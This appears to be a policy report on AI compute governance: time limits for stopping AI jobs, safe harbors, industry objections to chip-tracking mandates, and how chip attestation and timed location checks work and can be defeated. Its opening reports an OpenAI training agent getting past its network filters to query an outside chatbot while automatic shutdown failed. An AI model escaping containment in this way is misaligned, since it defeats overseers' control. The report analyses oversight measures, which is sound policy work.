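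This is unusually precise for a public statement, but a regulator could not enforce it as it stands. The most important problem is when the clock starts. On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent in training found a gap in the network filters around it and began sending questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. If the order to stop came only at the end of that period, the shutdown might still have met a 35-second limit that starts when somebody gives the order.

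A legal version would have to settle at least these points:

| Element | OpenAI's published account | A possible performance standard |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the clock | A decision to intervene, or receipt of the stop order | The moment a person or monitoring system issues the order, in a log that the job cannot alter |
| Time before the order | No limit | Within 15 minutes of a serious alert, staff stop the job or record a reason for letting it continue |
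| End of the clock | Model output stops | The last output or action by the job, any copy of it and any job it started |
| Jobs covered | Research jobs | Every research, testing and internal job using a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, on owned or rented machines |
| Test | None specified | Unannounced stop orders for randomly chosen jobs, under an independent tester, including at peak load and with parts of the control system switched off |
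| Allowed failures | None specified | No more than 1 percent of orders take over 35 seconds, and any that takes over five minutes is a breach by itself |

The figures for alerts, failures and the outer limit are only examples, but 15 minutes looks feasible, since OpenAI's employee acknowledged the September alert in three. A stricter standard would measure the time from the agent's first forbidden question, when the danger began, so the company would have to detect the problem quickly as well as respond to it. The company would also breach that standard whenever its monitoring missed something for more than a few seconds, which no current system could reliably avoid.

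The allowed failure rate determines how much testing the rule needs. If the true failure rate were 1 percent, the chance that 299 random tests would all succeed would be 0.99 to the 299th power, or just under 5 percent. So 299 successes in a row would give a regulator 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 percent. If one test failed, the company would need 473 tests in total for the same confidence. Lowering the limit to 0.1 percent would require about 3,000 successes in a row. Each test interrupts a job, but a company can pause and resume many jobs with little disruption. Several hundred tests a year would be a small burden for a laboratory that runs thousands of jobs.

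The rule also needs careful drafting about which systems it covers. OpenAI says that Control Room connects every research job that runs a model. The Chinese report says the automatic refusal covered all research on frontier models, that OpenAI was extending it to other research, and that OpenAI has separate procedures for taking down its public services. A rule for "all jobs" would therefore have included systems that the 35-second figure does not describe. Stan notes, citing Bloomberg, that large models run across data centers around the world and that a company may not control all of them, so the version above includes copies and rented machines.

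This standard does not mention Control Room or any chip, so a company could meet it by withdrawing permissions, as OpenAI does, or by cutting network connections or electric power. The operating licenses that CNAS proposed would block a chip when its key expired, so a job could run until the expiry date unless the rule also set a time limit. If it did, that limit would determine when the job had to stop, and supporters of performance standards would ask why the rule should also specify the key.

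OpenAI controls its own system. An operator determined to continue a computation could bypass its own software and pay the penalty later, whereas a chip with a secure license would stop anyway. The 35-second standard suits operators who want to be able to stop their models but might be careless or slow.

Politicians are already asking for the power to stop AI systems without settling these details. Stan describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a dangerous system slowed or shut down. In September, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order that calls for a kill switch for the most advanced models and regular checks on whether it works. Those checks need a definition of a working kill switch, and a standard that sets a time limit, a test and a failure rate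 would supply one.

### Help for operators who want instructions

A small neocloud with 2,000 rented-out chips and two security staff may prefer a plain equipment list. Unlike OpenAI, it doesn't have the engineers to design its own system, and it would have little idea what to buy if the rule only required it to withstand a criminal syndicate. It would have to pay consultants to design its defenses and then argue with an inspector about whether they were good enough.

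Regulators in other fields address this with a safe harbor, a provision that protects a party from liability if it takes specified steps. A common form is a "deemed to comply" list. The law sets the outcome, and the regulator publishes methods it accepts in advance as achieving it. A company can comply by following a listed method or by showing that another method achieves as good a result.

For decades, building codes have set outcomes and left the means open. *The Role of Standards* (Bukowski, 2002) describes performance-based codes as a hierarchy, with broad objectives at the top, such as the safety of people in a fire. Below them are statements of what the building must do to meet each objective, and then specific performance requirements. Codes in countries such as Australia add ready-made solutions at the bottom. The builder of an ordinary house can follow these specifications for walls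 and exits, while the architect of an unusual tower can use engineering analysis to show that people would have time to escape.

The same structure could apply to a rule requiring an operator to keep its 1,000 exported accelerators at the approved site. BIS would publish several accepted methods, perhaps firmware that responds to a landmark server every day, or sealed racks with cameras and a monthly count by an outside auditor. A small operator would pick one and follow the instructions. A large cloud company could instead apply for approval of its own tracking system. The listed methods should come from more than one supplier, or the list will give a single supplier the same market power as a mandate would.

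The legal effect of following the list needs as much care as its contents. Suppose smugglers steal 50 chips from an operator that followed an accepted method. If the law deems the operator to have complied, it pays no penalty, and the government bears the risk that its list was inadequate. The law could instead presume compliance unless the government proves that the operator knew of a weakness and ignored it. A weaker version gives the operator only a defense to argue in court. Ohio adopted this version for data breaches in 2018. A business whose security program reasonably conforms to a recognized framework, such as NIST's, can use that fact as a defense against certain lawsuits. The first version helps small firms most, because they know in advance that following the list protects them from penalties, but it also gives them the least reason to do more.

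Lists can also bring back the faults of equipment mandates. If proving an alternative is slow and expensive, nearly everyone will follow the list, and operators will have little real choice. A list that nobody revises will also protect operators who use methods that attackers have learned to defeat. If each entry expired, perhaps two years after its approval, the regulator would have to review it. The regulator could do so without changing the underlying law, and an operator with a better method would not have to wait for the review.

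## Industry objections to chip mandates and the replies

The chip industry's trade groups oppose any new legal requirement for chip features. They would rely instead on existing export law, more enforcement funding and voluntary tools. Many of their objections concern new hardware or a remote off switch, but the Chip Security Act would accept several ways to verify a chip's location, some of which need nothing new on the chip.

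The industry's earlier, simpler objection was that there was "no evidence" of chip diversion, a claim that the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, attributes to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, that smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips into China. In written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he added that no company could stop smuggling alone and that industry and government would have to work together. Huang did not mention the bill. The two sides now disagree mainly about how to stop the smuggling.

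### "New, untested, and potentially infeasible"

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia and AMD, opposed the Chip Security Act on March 3, 2026. In the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), its president, John Neuffer, said members could not support blanket mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". The phrase refers only to mechanisms on the chip, though news reports have since applied it to chip tracking in general. It does not describe audits that count serial numbers, which are not new and do not use an on-chip mechanism.

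The objection counts mainly against location signals, because the bill would also accept inspections and company attestations. Under the location-signal option, a GPU would have to signal its location when it comes online, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

Even on signals, Nvidia may have been more optimistic in private. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the bill, discussed the technical details with Nvidia representatives. He told MIT Technology Review on November 12, 2026, that their reaction had been "yeah, of course we can do this". According to Newsroom America's summary of the interview, Foster said Nvidia never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account. Foster is a former particle physicist who has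 designed computer chips, so he seems unlikely to have misunderstood the technology. But he also wants the bill to pass, and nobody else has publicly described these conversations.

There is better evidence that some form of tracking is possible. Before the bill was introduced in May 2025, Foster told Reuters that much of the necessary technology was already in Nvidia's chips, and independent experts told Reuters the same. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes Nvidia as saying that location verification by software is "technically feasible to develop", and adds that working prototypes exist on H100 chips. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips and can indicate which country the chips are in.

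On November 30, 2026, Nvidia went further and said it would make Fleet Intelligence mandatory for neoclouds outside the United States, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026). The tool already covered more than 100,000 data center GPUs, which is a serious trial but a small share of the market. Even if each of those GPUs were as powerful as five H100s, 100,000 of them would be only 2.5 percent of the 20 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI estimates exist worldwide.

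Foster's account, if accurate, settles only whether Nvidia can make chips report their location, not whether it can stop smugglers from faking the reports. When Reuters asked whether Fleet Intelligence could prevent smuggling, Nvidia would not elaborate. Huang was more positive in his December testimony, saying the tool helps "detect and prevent" smuggling.

The trade associations also want more testing than any prototype can provide. The Action Fund quotes them as saying the technology must be "validated at a global deployment scale" before the law takes effect. The Action Fund calls this a Catch-22, since nobody can test a feature worldwide without first deploying it. The associations propose starting with a feasibility review led by NIST. Such a review could find design flaws but could not reproduce how smugglers would behave with millions of dollars at stake.

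A gradual rollout would better address both sides' concerns. BIS could require location signals for one chip model or one group of countries, publish how often the checks fail, and extend the requirement only if the results were good. The objection that the technology is untested also weakens with each month that Nvidia's customers use Fleet Intelligence.

### Backdoors and the Clipper chip

Nvidia made its best-known argument against built-in controls in August 2025, in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. Reber (2025), the company's chief security officer, wrote that Nvidia's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". A backdoor is a hidden or deliberately built way around a system's normal protections, and a kill switch lets somebody disable a device remotely. Reber pointed out that hospitals use the GPUs in scanners and that air-traffic radar systems depend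 on them.

The Chip Security Act is narrower than a mandate for a kill switch in every GPU, so the industry's objections are less worrying than they would be against such a mandate. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, explains that the draft bill explicitly excluded consumer hardware and edge devices, which process data where people use them instead of in a data center. The draft also avoided language suggesting a mandatory kill switch.

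Nvidia's post compares built-in controls to the Clipper chip, a telephone encryption chip that the National Security Agency designed and the Clinton administration announced in 1993. Each chip scrambled calls using a strong cipher, but two government agencies each held half of a copy of the chip's unique secret key. Police with legal authority to listen in could obtain both halves and decrypt the calls. Companies did not have to use the chip, but the government hoped that its own purchases would make it a standard. Critics objected to giving the government keys to private conversations, few buyers wanted the chip, and the plan had collapsed by 1996.

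Clipper also had a technical flaw. With each call, the chip sent a block of data that police needed to recover the encryption key, and the receiving chip checked that the block was valid. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, noticed that the check relied on a 16-bit number, which has only 65,536 possible values. A user could try random blocks until one passed, which Blaze estimated would take 42 minutes on average on a related device. The call would still be encrypted, but police couldn't use the block to recover the key.

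The comparison to Clipper is weak for location checks. Clipper required the government to hold secret keys that could decrypt people's conversations, but a location check requires no such secret. The chip signs its reply with a private key that never leaves it, and the party checking the reply needs only the matching public key. A public key can only verify these signatures, so someone who stole the government's entire list of public keys could not impersonate the chips or read customers' data.

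The comparison is much stronger for operating licenses, which would stop a chip unless somebody regularly renewed its permission. A thief who copied the renewal key could keep smuggled chips running, and an attacker who disrupted the renewal service could shut down honest customers. This is what Nvidia means by a "single point of failure". Requiring several parties to approve each renewal would make theft harder but disruption easier, since attackers might need to stop only one of them.

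Blaze's discovery is also a warning for supporters of mandates. The flaw let a phone's owner bypass the government's built-in control, rather than letting strangers listen to calls. Owners of smuggled chips would have the same incentive to bypass the controls on their chips.

Reber's post also rejects the comparison between a GPU kill switch and the "find my phone" feature on smartphones, arguing that phone owners control that feature and can choose whether to use it. The difference is real, but Nvidia has since moved away from purely voluntary tools. Neoclouds outside the United States will no longer be able to refuse Fleet Intelligence, although it is software, not a hardware control.

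### A new point of attack

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that hackers who found a flaw in the required mechanism might be able to locate chips used in sensitive government and military work. Chip makers sell the same products in the United States and allied countries as they do elsewhere, so these chips would contain the mechanism too.

Any new code on a chip can contain errors, so signal-based methods do carry a security risk. The risk depends on what the code can do. A function that only sends a signed reply gives an attacker far less to exploit than one that accepts commands to slow or stop the chip. The Action Fund points out that the chips already report their temperature and power use, so a location reply would not be their first outside connection. Designers could also leave the function off chips for domestic customers, although smugglers would then have a reason to buy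 the domestic version.

Tracking chips manually avoids the risk of flaws in the chip, but location records could still be exposed. If auditors count the chips at every foreign site, someone will hold a list of serial numbers and addresses that a foreign intelligence service would want to steal. Any duty to track chips creates such a list, whatever equipment the operator uses. The government could reduce the risk by keeping military sites off the list and having a separate auditor hold each company's records.

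Supporters of the bill reply that it may not be read as requiring a kill switch or geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside an approved area. CSIS adds that the draft would prohibit any feature that could weaken cybersecurity or disable a chip without due process. The Commerce Secretary would also have to ensure that required mechanisms did not introduce exploitable vulnerabilities. These provisions are a good answer to the claim that the bill mandates a kill switch but a weaker one to the concern about accidental flaws, because engineers cannot guarantee that a mechanism has no vulnerabilities even if the law forbids them.

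Opponents also worry about what the bill could lead to. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, it would direct the Commerce Department to assess, but would not require, further mechanisms that could verify a chip's workload, reduce its performance or shut it off. Foster told Reuters in 2025 of plans for rules that would prevent unlicensed chips from starting up, and in November 2026 announced plans to introduce a bill in the new year that would require licenses to operate advanced GPUs. The industry therefore has good reason to expect a debate about remote disabling, even if the current bill rules it out. That is a reason to oppose the later bill, but it is a reason to oppose the current one only if location tracking would make the later bill easier to pass.

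### Foreign buyers

The association also says that rushing to require unproven features could undermine global trust in American chips. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, published the week before a House committee was due to consider the bill, accepts that companies may have good commercial reasons to verify where their chips are. But it warns that a government mandate would create an impression of growing US control over the whole range of American AI products and lead customers to doubt the products' security and privacy.

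An early example came from China in July 2025, when regulators summoned Nvidia over possible security risks in the H20, a less powerful chip it had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. According to Fortune (2025), the regulators cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking, and unnamed American AI experts as saying that Nvidia had mature technology to track, locate and remotely disable its chips. A few days later, Nvidia published a post denying that its chips had backdoors.

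So the proposal alone gave China grounds for complaint. But no tracking law existed at the time, and defeating the bill would not have removed the suspicion. China also had other reasons to discourage purchases of the H20, including its wish to build up domestic chip makers.

Sales figures do not separate these causes. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of H20 chips in the quarter that ended in April 2025, and only about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended in October. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, said that large orders had not materialized because of geopolitical issues and stronger competition in China. Between those quarters, the US government stopped H20 exports and then allowed them again, while the Chinese government questioned the chip's safety. The fall shows that Nvidia can lose a large market quickly for political reasons, but it does not measure how many buyers elsewhere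 would leave over a location check.

China is also an unusual case, because US controls are aimed at its government. A neocloud in Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates might dislike tracking but still prefer Nvidia's chips to the alternatives. Nvidia's new requirement will provide better evidence. The objection will look much stronger if many foreign neoclouds switch to other suppliers in 2027. If few do, it will be hard to argue that a similar legal duty would drive them away, although some customers may accept a condition from a supplier that they would resent from the US government.

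Some companies argue that tracking would increase American chip exports. In June 2026 six firms, including businesses that would supply the tracking, signed a letter backing the bill, according to the NBC News story *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* (2026). Their argument is plausible because some lawmakers have resisted wider exports for fear of diversion, and reliable tracking could reassure them. But exports would rise only if the government approved more sales in return.

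The form of the rule affects how much it reduces foreign buyers' trust. A secret module designed to a US government specification would reduce it most. Buyers would more easily accept a method whose code outside experts could inspect, or a count by a local auditor. No version would satisfy a buyer who objects to answering to the US government at all, so part of this objection applies to every export condition, including those already in force.

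### Cost, offline sites and privacy

Neuffer called the proposed features "complex, costly, and unproven" but gave no cost estimate. The Action Fund answered that chips already send out so much operating data that adding location would require "minimal technical change". Both descriptions could be accurate for different designs, since new software for existing chips is much cheaper than a tamper-proof enclosure.

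Besides the cost of writing the software, there is also the cost of investigating false alarms. Suppose an operator has 100,000 chips that each answer one location check a day, and 0.1 percent of the checks fail for innocent reasons such as maintenance or a network fault. Somebody would have to investigate 100 false alarms a day. The operator could investigate only chips that fail for seven days in a row, which would remove most false alarms but give a smuggler a week's head start.

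Location signals have a further limitation. Some data centers are air-gapped, meaning that their operators keep them disconnected from the internet for security, and a chip there cannot answer a distant server. The Action Fund's reply is that the bill does not mandate a specific technology and that offline sites could use periodic audits instead. The three methods differ in other ways too:

| Method | At an offline site | New code on the chip | What it reveals | Main cost |
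|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facility inspection | Works if the inspector can enter | None | Serial numbers, the address and anything the inspector sees | Staff time and travel for each site |
| Company attestation | Works | None | Whatever the company reports | Record-keeping, and audits to catch false reports |
| Location signal | Does not work without a connection | Usually some | The greatest distance the chip could be from a known point | Software, servers and the investigation of missed replies |

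The reply therefore deals with the technical problem but requires more work from people. Smugglers could also exploit it by claiming that a chip that sends no signal is at an offline site. An operator that wanted the exemption would have to let an inspector in or have a trusted company vouch for it. Some military and intelligence customers would refuse both, so the government would have to make another arrangement for them or deny the sale.

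Privacy worries are reasonable, but people often conflate data about where a chip is with data about what it is computing. A chip's location usually reveals only the address of a data center, which the exporter would normally have to give on a license application. Data about the computation is far more sensitive. Power readings taken every few seconds could show when a customer starts and finishes a training run, even without access to the model. CSIS notes that the draft bill put off broader data collection of this kind until after a feasibility study. A rule could also limit a location signal to the chip's identity, the time and the reply.

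Nvidia's own tool, Fleet Intelligence, raises the same concern. Its records feed into BIS audits, as Stanciuc explains, so some customer information already reaches the government without a new law. A statute could at least specify what officials may collect, how long they may keep it and who else may see it.

### Who would gain

Chip makers have a financial interest in this dispute. A company that sells a chip to a distributor gets paid even if someone later smuggles the chip to China, while effective tracking might reduce its sales. This does not mean that Nvidia knowingly supplies smugglers, and Huang testified that he believed the company had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them or would do so. The industry would still bear the costs of a mandate, while much of the benefit would go to national security.

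The firms that signed the June letter have the opposite incentive, because a tracking law would create customers for tracking technology. The Action Fund has a political interest in stricter controls on AI. On its campaign page, it claims that Nvidia "will say anything to keep selling chips". That is a reason to check Nvidia's statements, but it isn't evidence about whether a particular mechanism works.

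Nvidia's position has also moved away from its trade association's. Bloomberg described the compliance program that Nvidia announced on November 30 as a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls. The announcement came a day before House lawmakers questioned Huang, so political pressure may explain its timing. Nvidia also supports efforts in Congress to codify the Commerce Department's rules on remote access to chips.

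A private requirement is less burdensome for Nvidia than a statute. Nvidia can change its terms whenever it likes, and its new requirement applies only to neoclouds outside the United States, not to foreign companies that run their own chips for their own use. Nvidia could even benefit from a mandate if BIS accepted only a system like Fleet Intelligence, since AMD and smaller chip designers would have to build their own before they could export.

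## Can remote attestation and location checks be relied on?

Nvidia's tracking requirement and most near-term tracking proposals rely on remote attestation, which identifies the replying chip and its firmware, and on timed replies, which limit how far away that chip can be. Together they can catch careless smugglers and help honest operators show that they comply. They are much less reliable against an owner with physical access to the chip, a large budget and little to lose.

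### How a chip identifies itself

Attestation begins at the factory, where the manufacturer gives each chip its own private key, stored where ordinary software cannot read it. The manufacturer also issues a certificate, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip.

Each time the chip starts, it calculates a digest of each piece of firmware before running it. A digest is a short number that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the code at all. Engineers call these digests measurements, and the chip stores them where later software cannot overwrite them. A measured start-up records which firmware ran but does not stop bad firmware from running.

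When a regulator, chip maker or other verifier wants to check the chip, four steps follow:

1. The verifier sends the chip a random number that it has never used before.
2. The chip puts that number and its measurements into a report and signs the report with its private key.
3. The verifier uses the certificate to confirm that a genuine chip signed the report, and checks that the random number is the one it just sent.
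4. The verifier compares the measurements with the manufacturer's list of approved values.

Without the random number, an owner could save one good report, replace the firmware and keep sending the old report. Because nobody can predict the number, a correct reply must be new.

Remote attestation services are already on the market. Intel offers one that supports two of Nvidia's data center GPUs, the H100 and the newer B200.

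### What a valid report proves

A valid attestation report is strong evidence that a device with a particular key had started with approved firmware when it signed the report, but it contains no information about where the device was. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a new location system, notes that Nvidia's attestation service covers a GPU's firmware and security mode but not its physical location.

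The attestation report also does not show who is using the chip or what the computation is for, since approved firmware can run both banned and permitted training jobs. "Approved" means only that the firmware matches the manufacturer's list. If that firmware has an unreported flaw, an attacker may be able to take over the chip after it starts, and the chip will still pass attestation.

An attestation report describes a chip at one moment, and somebody could unplug the chip a minute later. Continuing assurance requires the verifier to keep sending challenges and to decide what to do about a chip that stops replying.

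All of this depends on trusting the manufacturer, which issues both the certificates and the approved values. That is reasonable for a US export rule on Nvidia chips, but a rival government would be less willing to trust the manufacturer, which is why the flexHEG proposals include joint design and inspection.

### Distance from a timed reply

A location check adds a clock to attestation. A landmark server sends the random number, the chip signs it and replies, and the server measures how long the exchange took. Since no signal can travel faster than light, the server can calculate a limit:

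distance ≤ signal speed × (round-trip time − known processing time) ÷ 2

The processing time is how long the chip takes to sign its reply, and dividing by two accounts for the signal's round trip. Light travels about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 km per millisecond in optical fiber.

Suppose a server in Singapore queries a chip and receives its reply 2 milliseconds later, not counting processing time. No signal travels faster than light in a vacuum, so the chip must be within 300 km of the server. A chip in Beijing, roughly 4,500 km away, would need at least about 30 milliseconds to reply, or about 45 over a perfectly straight fiber. The reply therefore rules out Beijing, but it does not prove that the chip is in Singapore, because parts of Malaysia and Indonesia are also within 300 km.

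If the server subtracts 1 millisecond for signing and an owner finds a way to sign in 0.2 milliseconds, the chip could be 120 km farther away than the calculated maximum. A cautious verifier would subtract only the shortest time in which any chip could sign, or nothing.

An owner can always delay a chip's reply, which makes the chip seem farther from the server. Delay never makes it seem nearer, because the chip cannot sign the random number before it arrives and the reply cannot travel faster than light. Delay only enlarges the area where the chip might be. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) notes that this area could grow to cover the whole globe, which would itself be suspicious. A fast reply can therefore show that a chip is within its permitted area, but a slow reply does not prove that the chip was smuggled.

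The guarantee can fail if the connection is faster than the verifier assumes. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, 2024), the main early study of the method, warns that an owner with an unusually fast connection could beat a limit based on ordinary internet speeds. Aarne also worked on the CNAS and flexHEG proposals.

Estimating a chip's position is harder than finding the maximum distance it could be from a server. A verifier can estimate the position by combining the chip's replies to several servers, but the owner can distort the estimate by delaying some replies more than others. The study cites research in which such delays shifted an apparent location by up to 1,000 km and had a 74 percent chance of escaping detection.

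### Why honest chips fail

Internet traffic rarely takes a straight path. IAPS gives the example of a message from Moscow to New York that went through Stockholm, Munich and Helsinki, covering 11,050 km instead of 7,500. In the data IAPS used, the average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, though Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul as Shanghai is. In a location check based on signal delay, a chip that is where it should be but has a poor connection can therefore look the same as a smuggled one.

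Most GPUs cannot contact a landmark server directly, so the host machine's main processor must pass the messages along. That adds more delay, and the amount varies.

The study's example of a data center in Tokyo shows how much the assumed signal speed matters. The nearest landmark server was in Osaka, and a message took 4.665 milliseconds each way. At the speed of light in fiber, the chip could be no more than 933 km from Osaka, which excludes China. At the speed of light in a vacuum, the limit would be 1,400 km, just far enough to reach Shanghai, so this stricter check would fail to clear a chip that had never left Tokyo. IAPS expected such failures often, perhaps in more than half of cases.

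A verifier must therefore choose between a strict limit that no smuggler can beat but many honest chips would fail, and a looser one that a well-equipped smuggler might pass. The best way to reduce this tradeoff is to put landmark servers closer to the chips. A server in Tokyo should receive the chip's reply within a few milliseconds, and the verifier could then rely on the strict limit.

IAPS thought that several dozen servers would be enough worldwide, with more of them in places such as East Asia, where permitted and restricted countries are close together. It estimated that setting up the system and running it for several years would cost under $1 million in total. In their 2026 guide, Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, plus under $1 million to develop the firmware. Even the higher estimate is small for a company of Nvidia's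 size, so cost is a weak objection to this method.

Repeated measurements also help. An unsigned implementation outline, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, draws on interviews with seven professors. It suggests sending around 20 messages in a row and using the fastest reply, because congestion can only add time. Investigators would act only after a pattern of bad results over hours or days.

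If a chip at its declared location failed 5 percent of its daily checks at random, the chance of seven failures in a row would be less than one in a billion. But if the chip's traffic always takes a roundabout route, it will fail every day. Somebody would have to investigate that site once and then add a closer server or accept another kind of evidence.

The outline also proposes that landmark servers time their messages to one another to measure how delay relates to distance in each region. It would set the maximum distance for a given delay high enough to cover about 95 percent of those measurements. This would clear more chips that are where their owners say they are, but it gives up the physical guarantee, because in the other 5 percent of measurements a machine at a known place was farther away than that maximum.

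### What tests have found

There is little published evidence from real AI chips. Avellar and Grunewald report that engineers have built a rudimentary timed check for the H100, but they give no accuracy or false-alarm rate. The prototype is evidence that existing chips can take part in such checks, which matches Representative Foster's account of what Nvidia told him. It is not evidence that the check would withstand a serious smuggler.

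CSET puts the accuracy of timed checks at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which took the figure from Tech Times. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports a tracking law, uses a figure of about 50 miles (80 km). The unsigned outline cites research that achieved about 100 km in Europe with 80 landmark servers. The figures differ partly because accuracy depends on the number of servers and the quality of the local network.

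All three can tell Singapore from Beijing, but none can reliably distinguish two data centers on opposite sides of a city, or a site in Singapore from one just across the strait in Malaysia. If a license names a specific building, showing compliance requires some other proof, such as an inspection. *5G CATS* notes that CSET considered timed checks and physical inspections the most feasible combination.

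The most detailed recent results come from the *5G CATS* simulations. Rajaraman and colleagues propose building a 5G radio into the same package as the GPU, so that its replies bypass the owner's server. Each approved site would have its own 5G base station, run by a licensed carrier or another independent company.

In location checks based on reply times, variation in those times matters more than their average. A verifier must allow for slow honest replies, and a smuggler can use that allowance to hide extra travel time, at about 100 km of fiber per millisecond.

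| Result in the simulation | Ordinary 5G | Low-delay 5G |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the fastest honest reply and the cutoff | 39.28 ms | 2.60 ms |
| Extra distance that the gap could hide | About 3,900 km | 260 km |
| Replies rejected with 1,000 km of extra fiber | 0.4 percent | 100 percent |
| Shortest tested distance at which every reply failed | 2,000 km | 300 km |

The results depend on favorable conditions. The simulation had a single chip 300 meters from an otherwise idle base station, while a real site might have thousands of chips sharing a base station. But the simulation also left out two features of low-delay 5G that should make replies faster. The design would need new chips, so it could not be used on those already sold.

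The same work shows why a chip should not shut down for good after one failed check. The cutoff was set so that one honest reply in 1,000 would fail. With a permanent lock, 11 of 20 honest chips locked themselves within 1,000 checks.

The researchers then tried a milder rule, under which a chip that failed a check paused until its next successful reply, and the verifier flagged it after nine failures in 1,000 checks. This rule flagged all 20 chips whose replies had traveled an extra 100 km and none of the honest chips. The researchers acknowledge that 20 chips are too few to establish a false-alarm rate.

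### What location leaves out

A timed check works only when the chip has power and a network connection. Avellar and Grunewald point out that it cannot detect diversion during shipping or storage. If a chip disappears on its way to a data center, somebody must notice that it never sent its first reply. That requires a list of the chips that should have arrived and a deadline for switching them on.

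A timed location check also cannot detect a Chinese company that rents a chip in Malaysia, because it locates the chip without identifying the user. Enforcing the November 2026 BIS rule on such rentals depends on knowing who the customers are, which more precise timing would not show.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is a commercial product that includes attestation, though it is mainly a maintenance tool. Nvidia described it in a blog post, which *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) dates to May. The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent collects data on power, temperature, errors, network links and GPU usage, and sends it to Nvidia's cloud service. The operator can then see all its GPUs on one screen and receive fault warnings.

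The agent can read the server's settings but not change them. Nvidia has published the agent's source code so customers can check what it collects. The service is free.

To check integrity, the agent follows the attestation steps above. It gets signed measurements from the GPU and sends them to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service, which compares them with reference values Nvidia created when it built the firmware and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or whenever the operator asks.

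The blog post does not explain how the tool determines location. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool uses data from the servers and the delay in their communications. That fits with Avellar and Grunewald, who write that Nvidia confirmed it was developing a location check based on communication delays with Nvidia's own servers.

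Support depends on the generation of the chip:

| Nvidia generation | Example | Monitoring | Attestation through Fleet Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ampere | A100 | No | No |
| Hopper | H100, H200 | Yes | No |
| Blackwell | B200 | Yes | Yes |
| Vera Rubin | Rubin GPU | Yes | Yes |

Intel's service can attest the H100, so the gap for Hopper chips is in Nvidia's product, not the chips. This gap matters because smugglers want older chips too. Rajaraman and colleagues describe an October 2026 indictment over servers worth more than $300 million that allegedly went to China containing Nvidia A100s, H100s and two consumer models, the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090. Of these GPUs, Fleet Intelligence supports only the H100, which it cannot attest.

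On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that non-US neoclouds must use the tool, and said it would also continue to check sites in person after delivery. By then, the tool covered more than 100,000 GPUs. For comparison, *Should We Track AI Chips?*, a CSET article (Tavenner, 2026), cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

According to Voltgrid News, Nvidia's announcement did not include a start date, a list of the chips covered or the consequences for an operator that refused. Such an operator might lose commercial benefits. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* described an earlier report that cloud providers in Southeast Asia had to join a monitoring program to qualify as official partners.

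Some sellers will accept the tool if it speeds up approvals. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, a server company with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would adopt it if that helped customers get GPUs. He also worried that the new US rules were slowing sales to customers who had already passed background checks.

The tool's main weakness is that the agent runs on the operator's own server, and Rajaraman and colleagues point out that the operator can disable or remove it. The operator cannot easily forge the GPU's signature, but it can stop the reports. Nvidia would notice that the reports had stopped, but it would not know whether the chip had broken, lost its connection or left the country.

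Fleet Intelligence is therefore most useful with operators who want to keep buying from Nvidia. A front company that plans to make one large purchase and disappear has little reason to keep the agent running.

### Owners who attack the chip

IAPS divides potential cheaters into three groups. Some, such as large US technology companies, would spend little on cheating and badly want to avoid discovery. Others, such as shell companies, would spend much more but still want to avoid discovery. The third group, including some states, would spend heavily and not care about being discovered.

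IAPS expects even an imperfect location check to deter the first group and probably the second. It would mainly raise costs for the third group and occasionally catch someone in it. The study compares the check to a spam filter, which is worth having even though some spam gets through.

The most serious threat from the last two groups is theft of the private key. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) says that Nvidia did not design its confidential computing system, which protects the keys, to resist advanced attacks by people with physical access. James Petrie, one of the flexHEG researchers, is quoted in AI Frontiers as saying that Nvidia's key is on the chip and very difficult to remove. A government might still think it worth the effort.

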